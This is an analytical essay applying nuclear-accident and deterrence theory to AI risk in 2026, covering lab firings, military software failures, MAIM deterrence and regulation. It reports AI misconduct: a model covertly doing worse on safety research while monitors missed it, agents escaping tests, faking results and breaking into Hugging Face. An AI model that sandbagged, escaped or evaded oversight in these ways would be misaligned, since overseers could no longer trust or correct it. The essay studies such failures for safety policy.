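On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press gives both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on sensitive information. It also said the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job.

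Outsiders cannot settle this without seeing the messages. OpenAI had good reason to worry about secrets that autumn, because it had just found a recording device in an executive conference room in a separate incident. But the effect on other employees depends less on who was right than on what they believe will happen to them. The three researchers wrote that they feared the company's communications about the case had discouraged open disagreement. Sagan's operators kept quiet about mistakes for a similar reason. The November rules for embedded assessors may help if employees trust them.

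Others left by choice, including Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September. He warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (September 2026). David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when necessary. Robinson's job gives his opinion some weight, but two resignations are little evidence of what thousands of colleagues think.

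Resignations also change the organization left behind. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026), the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded staff to resign. If many did, the companies would lose some of their skill and reputation, which might push them to change, but they would also lose the people most likely to stop a test. Peurifoy made American bombs safer because he stayed at Sandia and could refuse to sign.

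### A promise dropped and a hidden shortfall

Anthropic had promised since 2023 to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The Center for AI Safety cited this decision that November when it organized a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" (*Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, The Next Web, November 2026).

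One argument for the change is that a developer's restraint may achieve little while its rivals carry on. By Barkett and colleagues' test, however, a revision prompted by what competitors might do is a worse sign than one prompted by new evidence about safety. OpenAI's pauses also weaken the claim that competition prevents any company from stopping alone, although the pauses were short and some work continued.

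Anthropic says its commitment to safety has not changed. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that the company believes its guardrails prevent the kind of behaviour that might make a pause like OpenAI's necessary. This belief is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own disclosures that summer, which included models breaking out of cybersecurity tests.

OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 16 per cent of the graded items when the instructions described capabilities research, but about 10 per cent when they described safety research. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no gap. OpenAI's monitors, a newer kind of warning system, mostly missed the behaviour, and the company did not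 find its exact cause.

The drop was associated with ethical doubts the model expressed, and some of the tasks were unpleasant, such as teaching models to evade monitors. OpenAI thought an open refusal would arguably have been right in many of these cases. Researchers would at least have known from a refusal that something was wrong. Instead, they could have concluded that a line of safety research was unpromising when the model had simply done it badly. This matters more because OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing this example, but a developer now has to check for concealment in its tools as well as among its staff.

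### The Patriot and other military software

Armed forces have relied on automated weapons for decades. The software in the older cases followed fixed rules instead of learning from data, but its users also had to decide when to trust it.

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that can detect, classify and fire at incoming missiles largely by itself. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March, one unit shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members. A British inquiry found that the Patriot had classified the Tornado as a missile homing in on its radar, using criteria that were too broad for the threat from Iraq. The aircraft's identification signal was probably not working. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and no direct link to their headquarters. On 2 April, another unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its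 pilot.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the army had trained Patriot operators to trust the software. Exercises had already exposed problems with identifying friendly aircraft, but nobody had fixed them. The board also explained why even a rare error was dangerous. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while the Patriots engaged only nine ballistic missiles. The radars of the roughly 60 Patriot units in the field may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. A system that fires wrongly once in a million observations will, on average, do so twice in two million.

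The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Machine Failing*, published in the *Texas National Security Review* in the winter of 2024–25, that the problems behind military software accidents usually start years beforehand, when the military buys and develops the software. If officials fix the requirements at the start and contractors then build to them in sequence, operators see the system too late to change much. Many accounts of the Patriot concentrate on the operators' final minute, and Ding thinks both normal accident theory and high-reliability theory pay too little attention to how the software is bought and developed.

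Ding's cases include the Patriot, the *Vincennes* and the destroyer *John S. McCain*, which collided with a tanker near Singapore in 2017, killing ten sailors. The *McCain*'s crew had accidentally transferred steering to another control station through a confusing touch-screen system and thought they had lost steering altogether. Ding contrasts these accidents with the 2021 airlift from Kabul, where developers worked closely with the people using their software. Four cases can show how late feedback leads to accidents, but not how much of the military's accident rate is due to late feedback.

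His argument is partly encouraging for AI developers, which hear from users every day and can change their products quickly. The Hugging Face incident shows the limits of that advantage. OpenAI built the models, ran the tests and employed the people who monitored them, yet what one team learned in May did not reach the leaders who needed it in July.

### The school at Minab

A much deadlier case from 2026 remains in dispute. In the American and Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February, Palantir's Maven system, which uses AI to help select targets, contributed to strikes on more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) describes press reports, based on accounts from American officials, that attribute the school strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and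 too much reliance on AI.

Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026) reports that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

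These explanations are compatible. Old intelligence could have put the school on a target list, and people who trusted the system could have failed to question it. The pace of the strikes doesn't rule out human review of each target, because 21 people could spend ten minutes on each of 1,000 targets in one eight-hour shift. But human review is a safeguard only if the reviewer can tell that the information is out of date, and more time doesn't help someone who is checking a target against the same old record.

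Responsibility was also divided among the company that made the model, another that built the targeting system, and the armed forces, which chose the targets. If Amodei did not know what his company's model had contributed, Anthropic could not learn from the strike or correct a fault in the model. The victims lived in the country under attack, so the fear of suffering from one's own mistake, which Waltz relied on, gave the attackers little reason to be careful.

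### How many incidents go unrecorded?

These cases are not a representative sample. The public learned about OpenAI's agents because the company they attacked announced it, and about the Patriot because it killed allied airmen. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results. METR wants developers to track such incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones.

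Developers cannot be ranked by a count like this. The New York Times found the most worrying incidents at OpenAI. But *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (Axios, 2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions during its cyber tests, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and only two by GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer with many known incidents may have worse models, or it may test more and report more honestly.

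Anthropic provided a rare figure for how often models escape during testing. It reviewed more than 141,000 runs of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which models had escaped, according to 北京商报. That is about one incident per 47,000 runs. With only three incidents, the true rate could easily be three times as high or a fifth as high. The reviewers could also count only the escapes they recognized, and two of the affected companies had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them.

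Armed forces have stronger reasons for secrecy than companies do, and there is usually no outside organization like Hugging Face to announce their accidents. If an officer has caught an AI system's mistake just before a strike like the one on Minab, the record is probably still classified.

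## Which assumptions do security analysts make about AI?

Governments have to decide how to treat advanced AI before anyone has a good record of its accidents. The analysts who advise them therefore make assumptions about how states and developers will behave, many of which come from nuclear strategy.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, proposed a form of deterrence to stop any country from racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. In September 2025 Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, replied to critics. One of those critics was Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations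 in ASI Deterrence*, broke the argument into separate premises and estimated how likely each was. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.)

That same month RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, published five papers on the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most valuable work. Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, reached very different conclusions about how dangerous the race is. Two other RAND publications, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) and *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), focus on what happens when AI goes wrong.

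The table compares their answers to four questions.

| | Who is the actor? | What makes it careful? | Where do accidents come from? | What is the remedy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Rational states | Fear that rivals will sabotage a dangerous project | Automated research that outruns its safeguards, dependence on AI, or someone releasing an unsafe agent | Threats of sabotage, control of chips and models |
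| Delaney | The US and China, each as one actor | Fear of war and of losing sovereignty | A superintelligence with the wrong aims | Verification and safety research, whether or not deterrence works |
| Kreps | States | Good information about rivals | Misread signals and AI errors | Faster, more open development |
| Brundage | Companies and countries | Very little, unless incentives change | Corner-cutting and speed | Common standards, audits, rewards and penalties |
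| Fearon | Nuclear-armed states | Fear of retaliation | Laboratory accidents, mentioned briefly | Secure nuclear forces, limits on dangerous biology |
| Mueller | National leaders | The expected costs of attacking | Accidents do not start wars | Defence, threats and reassurance |
| Vaynman and Volpe | Leading states and companies | Commercial and strategic advantage | Hardly discussed | A cartel that keeps military AI recognizable |
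| Somani and colleagues | Developers and governments | Reporting rules and safety culture | AI that evades oversight, and missed warnings | Emergency plans and exercises |
| Jackson | Firms and nations | The wish to keep more of AI's benefits | Unforeseen interactions in complex systems | Resilience |

Jackson opens with a quotation from Perrow and takes his main premise from *Normal Accidents*. The reference lists of *Superintelligence Strategy* and of the RAND and Perry World House collection omit Perrow, Sagan and Waltz. Delaney does not discuss any of the three, and neither do Hendrycks and Khoja. A missing citation proves little, since writers can reach the same idea in other ways. But the table shows that most of these authors start from states and their fears, as Waltz did, and say little about the people who run the systems.

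### Rational states and careless developers

Hendrycks and colleagues see two reasons for a state to fear a rival's superintelligence. The rival may be able to use it to dominate everyone else, or may lose control of it, in which case everyone may suffer. A state that expects either outcome will try to stop the project. It could use insiders or hackers to sabotage the training, attack a data centre's cooling system or, as a late resort, fire missiles at it. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states will hold back from a race because they expect this response, and they call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

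The states in this argument closely resemble Waltz's, but the developers do not. Hendrycks and Khoja call security at most AI companies "remarkably lax", and the original paper describes AI research as tinkering whose results often surprise researchers.

"Superintelligence Strategy" doesn't expect fear of an accident to restrain a government in a race. The physicist Arthur Compton would accept at most a three-in-a-million risk that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. The paper suggests that officials who feared losing to a rival might accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of an AI. Even 10 per cent would be about 33,000 times Compton's limit. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the paper's proposed deterrence regime, is meant to restrain such a government through the threat of sabotage by its rivals, who would share the damage from an accident but not the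 prize. This addresses the problem that developers would not bear most of the harm they might cause.

It is a weaker kind of deterrence than the nuclear kind, however. Iskander Rehman and other RAND analysts objected that a state which stops its own project loses about as much as one whose project a rival destroys. Suppose that success is worth V to the racing state, that sabotage stops the project with probability p, and that an attack costs the state a further C on top of the lost project. Racing then pays on average when

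(1 − p)V > pC, which is the same as p < V / (V + C).

If C is zero, racing is worthwhile unless sabotage is certain to work. If C equals V, sabotage has to succeed more than half the time to deter racing. When the loss from nuclear retaliation is 999 times the gain, a one-in-a-thousand chance of retaliation is enough to deter an attack. Nuclear deterrence can therefore work even if the retaliating side's organizations often fail, but MAIM requires spies and hackers to succeed most of the time.

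Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful without stopping every project. The threat of sabotage would force a determined rival to spend money on protection and might lead it to use less dangerous methods. They also doubt that a state would continue whatever the consequences once it expected a strong response. These are fair points, but a slower and better-defended project could still have an accident.

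Sabotage could itself cause confusion. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs are unpredictable, which helps to hide an attack. It also means that a developer could mistake an ordinary fault for an attack, or the reverse. An accident could also look like aggression. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026, OpenAI did not know for days that it was responsible. If the agents had broken into a Chinese government network instead, officials in Beijing would have had to decide whether to believe that nobody in the United States had ordered it.

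The paper proposes several ways to avoid misunderstandings, including an agreed scale of escalation, inspections and data centres far from cities. An agreed scale helps a government interpret a rival's deliberate actions, but it helps much less if the rival's own leaders don't yet know what has happened.

### Five views of one race

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell, thinks the most dangerous period is the one before AGI arrives, when states cannot tell how advanced their rivals are. She would shorten that period by developing AI quickly, and openly enough for governments to follow each other's progress. AGI could then help leaders simulate a crisis and see how a rival might interpret their moves. Miles Brundage, who runs an institute for AI verification and evaluation, thinks developing AI quickly is itself a cause of the danger.

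Kreps and Brundage disagree partly because they expected different timetables. Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, so slow development would mean decades of suspicion. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. On his timetable, faster development could not shorten the period of uncertainty by much, and there is very little time to make the systems safe.

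Better information would probably prevent some crises, but many Cold War near-accidents had other causes. In October 1962, officers at Vandenberg launched a test missile because it was scheduled, and officers at Malmstrom hid what they had done. A simulation of Soviet intentions would not have revealed either problem to the White House. Kreps sees a related danger in AI itself, warning that leaders may trust its output too much and that errors may build up over several steps. She wants armed forces to record known failures much as they keep maintenance records for aircraft.

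Brundage offers the most direct evidence about developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all said in their policies that they might relax their safeguards if competitors did. Outside testers were getting days or weeks with new models, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months. He argues that more efficient testing can't fully explain the change, because the companies should then have been fixing more of the known faults before release. Instead, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, and customers reported that coding tools were cheating.

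This is good evidence that competition shortened testing. It is weaker evidence for Sagan's theory, because a company that knowingly cuts corners has bad incentives, regardless of how well it is organized. Brundage would address those incentives by setting common standards, verifying that companies and countries follow them, and penalizing those that refuse. These measures would do less about the organizational failures that Sagan described.

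The analysts also disagree about whether wars could start by accident. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, presumes in a footnote that they do not, and calls the historical evidence for this strong. He sets aside the possibility that AI could start a war on its own because he considers it unlikely and avoidable, at least in the near term. He asks what would persuade leaders not to attack a rival's AI programme: strong defences, the threat of punishment, or a future they could live with. Brundage, by contrast, warns of a "flash war" in which automated systems respond to each other before people understand what is happening.

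The historical evidence supports Mueller, and Schelling had made the same point when he wrote that decisions cause war. But that evidence comes from wars in which someone had time to decide. The officers at Cheyenne Mountain who doubted the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 had minutes to compare their screens with the sensors. If armed forces let software make that comparison and respond, the historical record will no longer be much of a guide. They can still choose not to, so Mueller can reasonably call the danger avoidable.

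James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, uses complexity as an argument for peace. He doubts that AGI could give a state a reliable way to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces in a single attack. The attacker would have to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at about the same time, and could never rehearse the whole operation. If the attack took 1,000 steps and each worked 99.9 per cent of the time, all of them would work only 37 per cent of the time. For a 99 per cent chance of complete success, each step would need to be about 99.999 per cent reliable.

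Perrow would recognize the reasoning, but the same complexity also creates problems for the defender. Fearon answers the threat of AI hacking by recommending that states rigorously disconnect their nuclear command systems from outside networks. Sagan would question whether states would do this, given how long the US Strategic Air Command left its bombers exposed in the 1950s. Some other countermeasures Fearon expects, such as hiding nuclear weapons on the seabed or smuggling them into an enemy's country, would create new ways for accidents to happen, and he acknowledges that restoring deterrence could bring such dangers. He takes no position on AI systems that themselves threaten security, so his optimism about nuclear deterrence is not an argument that loss of control is unlikely.

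Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who study arms control, worry mainly about deception. Military and civilian AI look so alike that an inspector would need to see a country's secrets to tell them apart. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military systems recognizable, for example with digital watermarks or separate hardware. They expect companies to join for the money. American chemical firms, for instance, accepted the rules of the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost them $600 million a year.

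That example shows that commercial interest can bring a company into an agreement, but not that the company's engineers will carry it out well. One of the proposed markers might prevent accidents anyway, although Vaynman and Volpe suggest it for a different reason. They would require military AI to show how it reached a decision in a form people can check, which could have helped the Patriot crews of 2003.

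### Accidents as an everyday cost

Jackson gives organizations and accidents a much larger role. He argues that companies are putting unpredictable AI agents into systems that were already complex and tightly coupled, so we should expect "normal AI accidents" even if people try to prevent them. In a Deloitte survey of companies already using AI, only one in five said it had a mature way to govern autonomous agents. News reports have described agents leaking sensitive information and deleting a company's code.

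These examples show that AI often goes wrong, but not all of them are normal accidents in Perrow's sense. An agent that deletes the wrong files may simply have made a mistake that a backup would fix. Jackson would need cases in which several small faults combined unexpectedly. His practical advice still holds, because a business needs to recover from either kind of accident.

He would measure success by AI's benefits minus the losses from accidents and disruption. For example, the first country to adopt AI might gain 100 a year from it but lose 40 to accidents. A second country that starts two years later might gain the same 100 but lose only 20. Eight years after the first country started, each would have a net total of 480, and the second would be ahead from then on.

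On this account, carefulness is a competitive advantage, so a government in a race has a selfish reason to fund it. The argument works best for accidents that are frequent, survivable and harmful to whoever causes them. A company still has little reason to prevent damage that falls on strangers, and Jackson says he leaves aside how costs and benefits are distributed within a country. Resilience also cannot help much with an accident so large that nobody recovers. Jackson has written about the wide range of outcomes between abundance and extinction, where most accidents will probably fall, but people worry about loss of control mainly because it could lead to extinction.

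Somani and colleagues deal with that end of the range. They found that developers' safety frameworks set no clear threshold for declaring an emergency. They recommend escalation procedures with regular exercises, protection for whistleblowers and strong safety cultures. A high-reliability theorist would approve of all of these. Their report came out in July 2025, a year before the break-in at Hugging Face.

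### Do analysts expect worse accidents in China?

Some American analysts think a serious AI accident is more likely in China than in the United States. Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley argued this in a 2023 *Foreign Affairs* essay, "China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe", citing Beijing's tolerance of technological risk and its poor handling of past crises. Drexel later wrote two reports for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), written with Caleb Withers, recommended, among other things, that the US government plan for AI catastrophes abroad that might affect the United States. Fearon cites the second, *Promethean Rivalry* (2025), for its claim that AI could change warfare even more fundamentally than nuclear weapons did, a view he rejects.

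The documents in the table mostly lean the other way. Delaney says that treating a country as one decision-maker is somewhat accurate for China and less so for the United States, where private companies make many important decisions. Mueller describes China's AI enterprise as "more centrally controlled" and suggests Chinese leaders might doubt Washington's ability to control what an American company builds. Hendrycks and Khoja assume Chinese analysts are as alert as American ones. Brundage's examples of corner-cutting all come from American companies.

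Hendrycks and colleagues use foreign disasters, Chernobyl and Bhopal, to show what poor safeguards can lead to, although the Bhopal plant belonged to the Indian subsidiary of an American company. But they think anyone who attempted fully automated AI research at full speed would probably lose control of it, and they include an American crash programme in that warning.

Both beliefs about China are too simple. The Soviet crews who gave away the missile sites in Cuba showed that strong central control doesn't make a country a single actor. A strict hierarchy can also make reporting bad news more dangerous.

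This arguably makes Chinese organizations worse at learning from accidents. After two high-speed trains collided near Wenzhou in 2011, killing 40 people, workers quickly buried part of the wreckage, and many Chinese people suspected a cover-up. Sagan worried about secretive nuclear programmes for a similar reason.

But China's airlines went more than eleven years, from August 2010 to March 2022, without a fatal passenger jet crash. In 2019, China's aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX the day after the model's second crash, two days before the American regulator did. The decision may have been easier because the manufacturer was American. Even so, a country can have an excellent safety record in one industry and a poor one in another, so general claims about its safety culture are a bad guide to the safety of its AI developers.

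There is too little direct evidence about AI to settle the question. Most of the detailed accounts of AI agents escaping tests come from American companies, but that may only be because they disclose more. If American developers had 100 incidents in a year and disclosed half, while Chinese developers had 200 and disclosed a tenth, the public would hear of 50 American incidents and 20 Chinese ones. People might then wrongly conclude that the Chinese developers were safer.

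The likely pressures on Chinese developers could make them either more or less careful. Delaney reports that a larger share of influential people in China than in the United States doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. People who doubt this have less reason to guard against the dangers of superintelligence, but also less reason to hurry. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first and then copy and apply it, which would also ease some of the pressure on its developers.

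Sagan avoided this problem by starting with his own country. An American analyst who expects the first accident to happen in China should at least be able to explain why the causes already documented at American companies would not produce one at those companies.

### Hendrycks's two papers

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside, devotes a section to organizational accidents, draws on Perrow and recommends a stronger safety culture. *Superintelligence Strategy*, published two years later, cites that paper on the danger of flash wars and largely leaves organizational accidents out of its argument.

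The two papers are compatible on one point, because pessimism about AI companies supports the case for deterrence between states. If developers are likely to have accidents even when they mean well, other states have a reason to stop the most dangerous projects. The 2025 paper also retains some organization theory. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that well-meaning people in large systems can cause unintended problems, and they expect the same of large groups of AI agents.

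They don't apply this observation to the spy agencies and military hackers that would enforce MAIM. Those are large, secretive organizations with careers and budgets to protect, much like the ones Sagan studied. If an intelligence agency reviewed 200 large AI projects a year and wrongly judged 1 per cent of them to be bids for superintelligence, it would raise 20 false alarms over ten years. If there were one real bid in that time and the agency caught it, 20 of its 21 alarms would be false.

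Hendrycks and colleagues could answer that inspections would reduce the errors, and that governments would begin with mild sabotage, so a mistake need not start a war. They might also point out that nuclear deterrence has survived many false alarms. But officers handling a missile warning were safest when they did nothing, since their own forces could retaliate later. An agency that suspects a rival is weeks from superintelligence may believe that waiting is the most dangerous choice. The two papers are compatible only if such agencies are considerably more reliable than AI developers, and neither paper shows that they are.

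### When is it reasonable to treat a country as one actor?

Delaney openly states and defends the unitary actor assumption, which treats each country as a single decision-maker. He admits that private companies make key decisions about American AI, but expects the US government to take more control if China starts attacking data centres. He considers the assumption a reasonable simplification for studying how the two governments would then respond to each other.

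That is a good defence. A model that included every ministry, company and rivalry would be too complicated to predict anything. The decision to start a major attack also usually reaches the head of government, as it did before the strikes on nuclear programmes in Iraq, Syria and Iran. An analyst can learn a lot about whether China would fire missiles at an American data centre by asking what China's leaders would gain and lose.

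Delaney also allows that the assumption may be wrong. He puts the chance that China would expect a lone American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless at about 70 per cent. If China did expect this, he thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that it would delay American development by at least six months through sabotage or attack, and then a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying the three gives about 25 per cent. One of his reasons for doubting that China would act is that starting such attacks may be "psychologically and institutionally difficult", which would hardly matter to a unified actor. If he had been certain that China would act, the result would have been 42 per cent.

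The assumption works less well for questions about companies. Nobody at OpenAI decided that its agents should attack Hugging Face, so an analyst could not have predicted the attack from the company's interests.

State leaders have less control over covert sabotage than over a missile strike, but more than over a laboratory accident. A head of government may approve a general plan to interfere with a rival's AI projects without choosing the targets or understanding the software, which leaves much to officials whose work almost nobody outside their agency can check. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to start with sabotage because it is quiet and easy to deny, so their theory relies on the unitary actor assumption where it is unusually weak.

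## What would each theory have developers and regulators do?

Governments can also reduce the danger from AI developers at home, without threatening a rival. A deterrence optimist would first change what a developer stands to lose from an accident, a high-reliability theorist would first change how its staff work, and a normal accident theorist would first change what it builds. American states, the White House and the developers took steps of all three kinds in 2026, though many are voluntary or have yet to take effect.

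| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Incentives and practice: published safety frameworks, whistleblower protection, incident reports within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Incentives: published frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours, fines |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027, with audits from 2028 | Practice: annual independent audits |
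| White House Accord | Voluntary, with first deadlines on 31 December | Practice: internal teams, outside auditors, board committees |
| OpenAI's halt system and offline training | In use | Practice (the power to stop) and technology (separation) |
| OpenAI's safety cases | Early guidelines | Practice: written evidence before training continues |
| Dario Amodei's proposals | Not law | Practice and technology: outside testing, a waiting period, power to block training |

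### Making accidents expensive

Waltz expected people to be careful when they would suffer from their own mistakes. An optimist would therefore make developers pay for the harm they do to others. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). A company in Hugging Face's position could then claim its losses from the developer. Liability is much less effective against the largest disasters, because no company could pay for the damage.

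Penalties can apply before anyone is hurt, but the current ones are small. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) reports that the law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets a maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation. That is less than 0.2 per cent of a covered company's annual revenue. A developer that would lose $50 million in contracts by reporting an incident would save money by hiding it, even if the fine were certain. The law would deter concealment mainly because discovery would cause a scandal.

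Optimists also need the danger to be visible. California and New York make developers publish their safety frameworks, so that outsiders can compare a company's promises with its conduct. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a system for federal officials to vet advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before release. Newsday (2026) reports that developers can decline to take part. That September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the administration to publish its review framework so that Congress could use it when writing laws. A secret review may alert officials to a danger, but it can't make investors, insurers or customers more cautious.

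### The power to stop

On an aircraft carrier, the most junior sailor on the flight deck can halt a landing. OpenAI has built the technical part of a similar system. On 9 November, it announced Control Room, a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads, on its news page *Safety*. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that staff can order a research job stopped within 35 seconds, and that the system stops a job automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet.

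The automatic stop may matter more, because a faster switch helps very little if people need half an hour to decide whether to use it. If 700 agents, about as many as joined the July attack, each took one action a second, they would take 24,500 actions in 35 seconds. But OpenAI's rules give staff 30 minutes to establish that an alarm is false, and in that time the agents would take 1.26 million actions.

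High-reliability theorists would also want regular drills, especially since OpenAI's kill switch reportedly failed in September. OpenAI now has its strongest models continually test the barriers that contain its training runs, which should find holes that no employee would think of. But it also found that one of its models had quietly done worse work on safety research, so it needs a way to check that the models testing the barriers report every hole they find.

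Dissent needs protection too. SB 53 protects whistleblowers, but they usually speak out after their managers have ignored them. Barkett and colleagues would intervene earlier, by having companies record safety objections formally, answer them in writing and send them up a reporting chain that excludes the managers who face the deadline. They would also separate the authority to halt a release from the authority to ship it. Under such rules, the two OpenAI employees' warning to executives about poor monitoring would also have gone to someone with no release date to meet. A company could still answer every objection and change nothing, but there would be a record of what it knew.

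### Auditors who depend on the company

Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. A company monitors its models during training and use, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent board committee receives reports from all three. The last layer could help with structural secrecy, because warnings could reach the board without passing through the project's managers.

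On 3 December the signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed on dates. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying they will form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have the board committees meet by then. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026) summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

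Four layers provide less protection than they seem to if they all rely on the same records, because backups that share a weakness tend to fail together. An internal team, an auditor and a board committee that all relied on OpenAI's monitoring in July would have missed the attack on Hugging Face.

Illinois will go further than the accord. Its law is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). But a developer may release several models between audits. Audits can also become a formality. Barkett and colleagues warn that an organization can complete every safety process and still drift towards disaster, because the drift happens through those processes. They think adding rules alone is unlikely to be enough.

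They are also wary of auditors whom the developer chooses and pays, and propose evaluators with outside funding whose access does not depend on the developer's cooperation. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat supports them. In "Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors" (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues report that auditors hired by factories routinely recorded pollution just below the legal limit when it was actually above it. When the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and checked some of their readings, the auditors reported more truthfully and the factories polluted less.

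Auditing AI developers would be harder than measuring smoke. Barkett and colleagues point out that people learn to evaluate frontier models mainly by building them, so most of the expertise is inside the companies. Many good auditors will be former employees of a developer or will hope to work for one.

### Slack, separation and limits

In his chapter of the joint book with Waltz, Sagan recommended that new nuclear states keep very few weapons, store the components apart from each other and from the missiles or aircraft, and put civilian organizations in charge of the warheads, instead of imitating the superpowers. He wanted the United States and Russia to move in the same direction. A false alarm can't set off a disassembled bomb, and putting it together gives people time to find out what has happened.

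OpenAI's offline training follows the same principle. Perrow's followers would rather remove a connection like the one OpenAI's agents exploited in July than add another guard to it. But according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), the July break-in showed that isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models. OpenAI now also monitors most uses of its models, including every internal use that involves tools.

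Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put forward the most ambitious plan from a developer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. He also wants developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

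The waiting period would add slack to a process that AI is making faster. The first sign of trouble at OpenAI came in late May, and the company understood what its agents had done about eight weeks later, in July. A wait of 60 to 90 days would have been just long enough to find the problem, provided that someone was looking for it.

Such a wait slows progress. If a developer finishes a new generation of models every 180 days and then has to stop for 90, it will progress at two-thirds of its former speed. People will wait longer for new medicines, and foreign rivals that don't observe the rule may catch up. Jackson argues that careful adopters lose less to accidents, which would offset part of this harm, but only where the accidents are survivable. Approvals can also delay safety improvements, as they would have delayed NORAD's test centre if two false alarms had not hurried officials. A regulator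 with the power to block new models should therefore have a fast way to approve repairs.

Axios reports in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". He has a point about assessments and audits, which a rich company can afford more easily than a new one. But the waiting period would slow the leading developers most.

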